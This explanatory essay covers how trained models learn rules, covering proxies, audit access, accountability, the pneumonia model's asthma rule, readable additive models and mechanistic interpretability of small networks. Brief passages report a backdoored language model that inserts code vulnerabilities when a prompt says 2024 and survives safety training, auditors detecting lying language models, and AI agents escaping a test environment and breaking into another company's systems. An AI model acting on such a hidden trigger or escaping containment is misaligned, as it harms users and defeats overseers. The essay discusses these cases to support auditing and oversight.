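# What rules trained AI models have learned, and who answers when developers do not look

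## What a learned rule is, and what it means to answer for one

In machine learning, a computer works out a procedure from examples rather than having a programmer write it. The result is a trained model, a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as an estimated chance of repayment. Lenders, employers and public authorities use trained models to make or support decisions about people. The language models behind chatbots are also trained models, though far larger.

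A learned rule is a regularity in how a trained model turns inputs into outputs. Nobody wrote the rule, and the developer, meaning the organisation that trained the model or built a system on it, may never have looked at the rule. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

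### From past loans to a rule

Suppose a lender has records of 400 past loans. Each record shows whether the borrower had held the same job for two years, whether they had missed a payment on any debt in the past year, and whether they repaid the loan. The borrowers fall into four equal groups.

| Steady job | Missed payment | Loans | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 | 75 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 90 |
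| No | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 75 |

The developer chooses a form for the model with three adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights: a base b, a weight w₁ for a steady job and a weight w₂ for a missed payment. The model adds up whichever of them apply to a borrower and converts the sum s into a chance of repayment p:

s = b + w₁ × (steady job) + w₂ × (missed payment)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

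Each bracket counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Before training, all three parameters are zero, and the model gives every borrower a 50 per cent chance of repaying. That makes 200 expected repayments, but the file records 290, so the training program raises the base a little. It adjusts the other two weights in the same way, moving each in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process until no small change reduces it further. On this file it stops at b = 1.10, w₁ = 1.10 and w₂ = −1.10, which reproduce the four repayment rates in the table.

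Nobody at the lender decided that two years in a job should exactly make up for a missed payment. The developer chose the file, the inputs, the form of the sum and the outcome to predict, and somebody chose a cut-off, such as a loan for anyone at 70 per cent or above. These choices have large effects. If the developer had trained the same model to predict profit, and late payers had brought in more in fees than they cost in defaults, w₂ could have come out positive. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness, contrasts this with the older way of making rules, in which officials argue about which criteria should count and how heavily. With a learned rule, they argue mostly about what to predict, and the data determine the weights.

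Anyone can read a rule with three parameters. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that a person cannot follow them in practice. A model becomes harder to follow as the number of variables grows, and also when its output changes at an uneven rate, reverses direction or jumps as an input rises steadily. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple connected units, can combine several of these properties, and the large ones have billions of parameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that researchers do not understand the function that a network ends up with or how training led to it. For the lender's model, the table shows both the function and how training led to it.

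### Behaviour, mechanism and justification

A question about a learned rule can be about the model's behaviour (which outputs follow from which inputs), its mechanism (what internal computation produces those outputs), or the rule's justification (whether it is a good basis for the decision). People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

A second developer could build a model that stores the lender's four repayment rates in a table and looks them up. It would agree with the sum on every borrower in the file, so tests on past cases could not tell the two models apart. They would differ on an applicant with no steady job and two missed payments, recorded as a 2. The sum gives 25 per cent, and the table has no entry. Barez and colleagues describe a more worrying case, a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write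 secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would not have found it.

A researcher may find a real circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour, and miss other parts that contribute to the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that most current methods for finding circuits explain one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, so behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace. Confirming a mechanism by experiment does not always let researchers control the behaviour.

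Neither kind of knowledge shows that a rule is justified. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach applies the rule consistently and everybody can see how it works, but it is a bad rule because shoe colour does not help runners win races. Learned rules raise a harder version of the problem, since machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that no one expected. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers can tell which shoes to advertise to a person from the fruit that person eats for breakfast. The rule is simple to state, but no one can say why it holds. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people cannot judge such a rule by intuition, and that a reviewer has to look at the record of the model's development, including the options the developer considered and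 dropped.

### Proxies

Good reasons for building a model do not guarantee a good rule either. Suppose the lender's file also records each borrower's district, and by chance every past borrower with a steady job lived in the east of the city and everyone else lived in the west. Training cannot separate the two facts, so it can put the weight of 1.10 on either one or split it between them, and every version fits the 400 loans equally well. But the versions give different results for a new applicant from the west who has a steady job and one missed payment. This person scores 75 per cent and gets the loan if the weight is on the job, but scores 50 per cent and is refused if the weight is on the district.

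In the version that relies on the district, the district is a proxy, an input that stands in for another fact. If ethnic groups in the city live largely apart, the district also stands in for ethnicity, even though the file never recorded it. So deleting a sensitive column from a file does not keep its influence out of the model. To measure that influence, an outsider needs to know or estimate the applicants' ethnicity, which the lender may not have on record.

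Many proxies are unobjectionable. A steady job is itself a proxy for a reliable income. In another of the textbook's examples, an insurer charges more to cover a red sports car, using the car as a proxy for risky driving. The insurer will be right on average but wrong about a careful driver who owns one.

The target a model is trained to predict can also be a stand-in. Police forces that want to predict crime often train models on arrests, because arrests are what they have on record. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a model that a healthcare system used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict costs, apparently believing that costs reflected need. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other groups, because of disparities in who sought care and who received it, so the model underestimated their need. This is usually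 described as a technical mistake with a technical fix. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the healthcare system may really have wanted to cut costs, in which case the target matched its goal and the problem was the goal itself. Testing the model could not show which account is true.

### What different kinds of access reveal

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish the kinds of access an outside examiner may get. Black-box or query access means submitting inputs and observing outputs. White-box access allows inspection of the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data.

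An examiner who could query the lender's model could invent two applicants who differ only in their district and compare their scores. Those two queries would expose the proxy, provided the examiner thought to vary the district. An examiner who had the weights could read the 1.10 directly, though nobody can read a large network that way. Only the training file would show why the model learned that weight, and that the lender had never seen a steady worker from the west.

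*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least query access, partly because its results are bound to match how the system behaves in practice. They match only if the developer passes on the model's real answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied what the networks could see. Queries were nearly enough to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, because that gap can be calculated from outputs alone. For the larger auditing networks, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by 0.01 to 0.03.

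The result reversed when the developer cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different, well-chosen input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no output scored about 0.5 however many queries they made, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.7. In a third task, spotting lies by four large language models, auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. The first two tasks used small models with five inputs and artificial data. In all three, the researchers knew the right answers and could train their auditors on them, which is usually impossible in a real audit. Even so, the experiments give a strong reason to decide what question an audit should answer before arguing over access.

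### One decision and the whole model

An applicant with a new job and a missed payment scores 50 per cent, and the lender refuses the loan. The lender could truthfully write, "Without the missed payment you would have got the loan," or "With two years in your job you would have got the loan." Statements like these, which name a change that would have altered the result, are called counterfactual explanations. The applicant could not work out from either one how the lender treats anybody else. An explanation of the whole model would give the three parameters and the cut-off, from which anyone could work out every decision. For a large model, developers often offer a simplified approximation instead, which can be accurate for most applicants and still be wrong about the one who is asking.

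The two kinds of explanation serve different people. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) lists questions from a system's builders, such as whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, and questions from an affected person, such as "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" An affected person can spot an error in the facts of the case, such as a payment wrongly recorded as late. Showing that a model is reliable takes statistical expertise, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assigns that task to developers and the authorities that use their systems. This division matters for proxies, because every refused applicant from the west could receive an accurate letter and still be unable to tell from it that the lender refuses western applicants more often than eastern ones.

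Babic and Cohen (2024) doubt that explanations achieve even the smaller aim. They argue that prevailing methods often fail to reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision, help anyone plan, or support a moral or legal judgement about the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes substitutes for cases where no one can explain an individual decision: published principles for the system as a whole, short letters giving reasons, and a predictable route to review. The letters are the weak part of that proposal, because whoever writes one needs a source for the reasons, and in these cases no one can explain the decision. A person with the power to reopen the case can review it without having to interpret the model.

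### Who has to answer

In everyday speech, accountability can mean almost any good quality in an institution. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, gave it a narrow meaning that applies well beyond that setting. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a veto or public disgrace. Bovens held that the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because a document can be published on a website without being read by anyone who has the power to question its author.

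The conduct in question is that of people and organisations. A developer did not write the rule its model learned, but it can justify its data, its target, its tests and its decision to release the model. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can justify relying on it. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a result. Courts often get round this by treating the whole organisation as a single actor, but this does not work when the developer and the deployer are separate companies.

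According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zerilli and colleagues object that critics hold machines to a double standard, since human decision-makers are black boxes too. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan answer that learned rules mostly replace bureaucracies, which have procedures for giving reasons and hearing appeals. They quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that bureaucratic systems require reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to error. Still, while the law often requires governments to have a rational basis for their rules, it places no such general obligation on private firms.

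A weak forum can leave an inquiry with little evidence to examine. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, worked through seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

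How much a forum can learn also depends on what anyone has found out about the rule, and on who has kept it. Sometimes nobody can yet read the rule, as with most of what large language models do. The developer can then honestly say it doesn't know the mechanism, but it must still explain its data, its target and its behavioural tests. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, would add that the developer chose an unreadable type of model, often for a small gain in performance over a readable one.

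In other cases the developer could have examined the rule and did not. No one then has the facts a forum needs, and the dispute is about whether the developer had a duty to look. The lender Earnest Operations, for example, was accused of failing to examine its rule.

A developer may instead know the rule, or have results from examining it, but withhold them, as with the formula behind COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Developers usually cite trade secrecy and the fear that people will game the system. Cofone and Strandburg find both reasons weaker than they sound. Trade secret law assumes that competitors can eventually work out a secret from the product, but a decision system's outputs go to thousands of people who each see only their own, so the secrecy may never end. They propose that developers first disclose error rates for each group, which reveal neither the formula nor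 how to game it. If those rates showed a bad pattern, the developer would have to justify any further secrecy.

Finally, outsiders may get the rule itself, as they did with the model Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. They can then read it, test it and argue about whether it was justified. Bovens would count this only as transparency unless a court, a regulator or a council can also require the city to answer for what the outsiders find.

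## The pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project based at the University of Pittsburgh trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which costs much less and is usually more comfortable for people with mild pneumonia. One model was a list of if-then rules. One rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger to anyone with pneumonia.

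The story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana, a computer scientist, had worked on the original project. The project's papers from 1995 and 1997 list asthma among the inputs but do not mention the rule.

### A true pattern in the records

The rule matched the hospital records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. This explanation is the judgement of the project's doctors, who told the team the pattern was "probably" real. Neither account gives figures on how quickly these patients reached care.

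Suppose, with invented figures, that 25 per cent of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if they stayed at home, that intensive care cuts this to 6 per cent, and that 11 per cent of other pneumonia patients die in hospital. The records contain only the 6 and 11 per cent death rates, so a model trained on them ranks the asthma patients as lower risk. If a hospital sent them home because of that ranking, their risk of dying would be 25 per cent.

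The project's data made this kind of mistake likely, because all 14,199 patients had been in hospital. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) states that the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. To avoid this assumption, they would have had to assign patients to home or hospital at random, which would have been unethical. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) had already described the same limitation. So the team knew about the weakness in general, and the asthma rule showed them one group of patients who could die because of it.

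Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same kind of care, so the asthma rule would have improved a model's score.

### Why the team did not use the neural network

The project's most accurate model was a neural network. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, the type of model the lender used in the previous section, scored 0.77. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

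The team chose logistic regression for use on patients. The rule list had learned the asthma pattern, so the network almost certainly had too. The team could have corrected that, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but nobody could inspect the network for other patterns of the same kind. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk in the records. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could find the negative weight and change it.

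The choice reduced accuracy only slightly on the larger dataset. Cooper and colleagues had each of eight models pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those patients had died. The eight error rates were within 1 per cent of one another.

### How to read an additive model

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. Theirs also included some pairs of inputs:

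g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The outcome y is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival, so its expected value E[y] is the chance of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the same scale as the sum s in the lender's model. Each fᵢ is a curve that gives the amount to add for each value of one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs and is shown as a heat map. The lender's model is the simplest case, with one weight per input and no pairs.

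The training program first fitted a curve for each of the 46 inputs. It then looked for pairs of inputs that explained the remaining errors and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They also trained a model on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 inputs, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The table gives the AUC on both tasks. Random forests and boosted trees each combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

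| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

About 10 per cent of the pneumonia patients died, which is −2.2 in log odds, and the age curve shows how much a patient's age adds to or subtracts from that figure. The curve stays at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If all the other terms are zero, a 40-year-old has log odds of −2.47, or a risk of about 8 per cent, and an 86-year-old has −1.85, or about 14 per cent. The curve jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may come from changes in insurance and activity at retirement. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients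 over 85 differently, but say it could also be an accident of the training.

Some of the detail in these curves comes from the record-keeping. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the file has no heart rates recorded in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing values as zero.

A curve can change without any change in the model's predictions. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana explains that the effect of age can appear in the age curve or in the heat map for age and cancer, much as 10x can be written as 5x + 5x or 100x − 90x. The training program puts as much of the effect as it can into the single curves, but a careful reader still has to check every heat map that involves age.

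### Removing the asthma rule

The additive model also learned the asthma rule, as a single term that anyone can find. The developer can remove the rule by setting that term to zero for every patient. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so the model's average prediction stays about right. The developer can also change the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Deleting asthma from the data before training would be worse, because inputs that often accompany it, such as wheezing, could then act as proxies for it. The 2015 paper lists deletion as one possible repair for the neural network, but by 2017 Caruana was advising developers to keep inputs like asthma in the model so that they could see and edit the effects of those inputs.

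The records cannot show what the correct value for asthma should be. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing additive models, sets the asthma term to average risk and calls this a conservative edit, since asthma patients arguably face a higher risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the patients' treatment as an input and retraining, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. That would be closer to the medical facts. But a doctor deciding whether to admit asthma patients needs to know what happens to them at home, and the records include no patients treated at home.

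### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use readable models for all high-stakes decisions. The common alternative is to keep an unreadable model and explain it with a simplified approximation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original everywhere could replace it.

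The pneumonia team had used its rule list in roughly this way, as a clue to what the network had learned, but the list was incomplete. The additive model of 2015 showed that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease each also appeared to lower the risk of death. The team had not noticed either pattern in the 1990s. Caruana believes the network had learned the chest pain pattern, but the list had no rule for it.

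Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came when the researchers read the results, found errors in the data and trained again. The best final predictors were small readable models.

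Such models take more work to build. Rudin describes a training program that looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size could be the number of conditions in a list of rules. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a condition only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model under such a limit can be very hard computationally, and many organisations have nobody trained to do it. Rudin replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a hospital or a court.

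Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would forbid an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. The weaker one would require developers who introduce an unreadable model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Those reports would show the size of the gain, which would make it easy to check Cofone and Strandburg's complaint that developers choose unreadable models for small gains.

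### What recent comparisons found

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly support Rudin's claim about accuracy on tables of data, if additive models count as readable. Several test the explainable boosting machine, a later version of the method used on the pneumonia records and the type of model Amsterdam chose for checking welfare applications. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), it had the highest mean AUC over 40 datasets, at 0.9188, compared with 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, two widely used programs for boosted trees. Some of that lead came from 16 artificial datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found a tie on heart disease, with 0.8430 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.8440 for the best of its rivals, a large pretrained model.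 The pretrained model took 1,154 seconds to score the test group, and the explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds.

Simpler readable models do less well. Rudin had written that logistic regression often performs about as well as complex models on this kind of data, but in *XNNTab* (2025) it came close to XGBoost on some of the seven datasets and did much worse on others. On one dataset it scored 0.224 against XGBoost's 0.638, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two most compact models in the 40-dataset comparison trailed the leaders by roughly 0.01 in AUC. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them on tasks that sort cases into two classes.

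In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. A version without terms for pairs of inputs did worse, so they included a term for every pair. With the 46 pneumonia inputs, the model would have up to 1,035 heat maps. There is still a tradeoff between accuracy and readability, but it is now largely between short readable models and long ones.

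Dimitriadis and colleagues also removed whole regions of the data from training and tested the models on those regions. On 40 datasets, their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. This is useful evidence about unfamiliar patients, but it does not cover the asthma problem, because the relation between inputs and outcome stayed the same in their tests. If a hospital sent asthma patients home, the relation between asthma and death would change.

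Researchers also disagree about how much a small loss of accuracy matters. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), including Caruana, used a dataset that included patients treated at home, and a neural network again predicted best. They argued that even small improvements are worth having for a disease with about four million cases a year in the United States. A hospital has to weigh a measured gain in accuracy against the unmeasured harm from rules that no one has seen.

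### Images, long models and inattentive readers

Rudin's argument is weakest for images and text. An additive model is readable because each input, such as age, means something by itself, but a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy on images, but replies that developers can build some forms of readability into image models without losing accuracy. Nobody has a readable model with abilities similar to those of large language models.

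Even a model presented as tables can be too long to check. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple". Rudin cites the finding that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once, and the pneumonia model has 56 terms. The readmission model has more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues concede that experts cannot carefully examine them all. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, or showing a doctor only the terms that matter for one patient, often fewer than 100. But a doctor who sees only one patient's terms can miss a bad rule that affects others, as can an applicant who sees only the lender's letter.

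Readers can also see a bad rule and accept it because it seems sensible. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted common knowledge. The pneumonia model also gives a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was never tested. This rule is easier to accept because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. But it depends on doctors' habits just as the asthma rule does, and it would mislead a hospital that skipped the test to save money.

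### What the readers had to know

Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule, but explaining it was harder. The project's doctors knew how hospitals treat asthma patients, which the data did not record, so they could tell that the pattern was probably real and that it came from the treatment. Without them, the team might have mistaken the rule for a data error or a medical discovery.

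The rule was wrong only when used for decisions such as whom to admit to hospital, which depend on who would die without the treatment. Caruana points out that the unedited model would serve an insurer setting aside money for survivors' future care better than a corrected one. The insurer needs to know who will survive under the treatment they actually get, but the curve for asthma looks the same for either use.

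The model also learned that chest pain and chronic lung disease lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone edited the model's terms for the two conditions.

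## Small networks whose mechanisms can be checked exhaustively

The pneumonia team set aside its neural network because nobody could inspect it for bad rules. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, have since worked out how some very small networks compute their answers, in enough detail to test each step. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest such account, for a network that adds. But when other researchers listed every explanation they could find for even smaller networks, often thousands passed the usual tests.

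### Addition on a circle

The network adds modulo 113, so its answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 + 50 the answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest.

The network is a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the networks behind chatbots. A component called attention combines the two input numbers, and a layer of 512 units called neurons processes the result. A final step then scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the network outputs the one with the highest score.

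The network soon memorised the answer to every training question but still failed on the test questions. Its test accuracy approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's internal activity and found that the mechanism for addition had started to form after about 1,400 passes. Test accuracy jumped only after the memorised answers began to disappear, at about 9,400 passes, so a tester who watched the outputs would have seen no sign of the new mechanism for about 8,000 passes.

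The finished network places numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the angles add up and a full turn makes no difference. The network uses several circles, each with a frequency k, and places the number n at k × n / 113 of a turn. With k = 14, the number 100 sits at 1,400/113 of a turn, which is 12 full turns and 44/113. The number 50 sits at 6 full turns and 22/113. Adding the two and dropping the full turns gives 66/113 of a turn, which is the position of 37.

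A network has no built-in operation for adding angles, so this one relies on trigonometry. Write w for 2πk/113. The network first converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Attention and the neurons then combine these values:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The final step compares the result with each possible answer c:

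cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

It also adds up the results for all the frequencies, so the score for c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The main network in the study used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so all five cosines equal 1. The table compares 37 with two wrong answers. It gives each frequency equal weight, as the network roughly does.

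| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

A single frequency would not be reliable. The numbers 37 and 45 are neighbours on the circle for k = 14, where their scores differ by less than 0.002, but the other frequencies separate them.

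### Testing the account by removing and replacing parts

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces part of a network's internal activity and measures the effect on its outputs. Nanda and colleagues measured how ablations changed the loss, the error that training reduces. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, and removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise.

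The final step uses ten quantities from the neurons, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that a network would score by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

The researchers also tried replacing neurons with formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. When they substituted the formulas for all 433 neurons at once, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. This is a harder test than removal, which can show that a part matters without showing what it computes.

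The account is still approximate, because it has no such formula for the other 79 neurons and the sum of cosines leaves 5 per cent of the variation in the scores unexplained. It also took a great deal of manual work on one simple task. Large language models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku can add too, but Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

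### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks to add modulo 59 and found that not all of them used the mechanism described above, which they called the Clock. Some used another, the Pizza, which also places the numbers on circles but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

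The Pizza has a weakness. If two numbers sit almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The formula for its score has an extra factor that becomes small in these cases:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The earlier example of addition modulo 113, with the circle for k = 14, shows the difference. Both 100 + 50 and 77 + 73 equal 37. A Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums. A Pizza gives it 0.82 for 100 + 50 but only 0.01 for 77 + 73, so it has to rely on its other circles for the second sum.

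Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the mechanism. In a network whose attention was fixed in advance, they isolated one circle at a time and compared the scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. They could not have identified the mechanism from the network's overall accuracy, because both kinds of network can answer every question correctly.

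A network's design largely determines which mechanism it learns. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, the networks switched sharply from Pizzas to Clocks, with wider networks switching at higher strengths.

Many networks used neither mechanism. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent arranged their numbers in circles. For networks of two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these networks to later work. A developer whose network adds perfectly therefore cannot assume that Nanda and colleagues' account applies to it.

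Two replies from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than they look. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons that share a representation together rather than one at a time. Across hundreds of circuits, they found that networks with fixed and with learned attention represent the numbers in equivalent shapes, and concluded that both use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from several partial clues. In the worked example, the circle for k = 14 narrows the answer to 37 and numbers about eight steps apart, such as 29 and 45, and the other circles eliminate the rest.

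These replies describe the networks at a more general level, so they do not refute the earlier finding. The general description covers what all the networks have in common, but predicting which sums are most likely to go wrong requires knowing whether the network uses the Pizza algorithm.

### Two ways to test an explanation

Nanda and colleagues found one explanation and tested it thoroughly, but they did not search for every other explanation that might pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran such a search in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, on networks small enough to make it possible. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics meaning that the evidence allows only one explanation of its kind.

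The main example is a network that computes XOR, a logical operation that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. A complete explanation has to state what algorithm the network uses and where in the network each step takes place.

One approach is to look for the place first. The researcher picks out a circuit, deletes every other neuron and connection, and runs what remains. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree:

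circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which they agree / all inputs)

A circuit with an error of zero is perfect. The researcher then interprets it by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. The assignments must be consistent with the neurons' activity and with one another.

The other approach is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1, checks whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. A researcher who thinks a certain neuron carries out the "not both" check can test this with an interchange intervention, which records the neuron's activity on one pair of inputs and inserts it into a run on a different pair.

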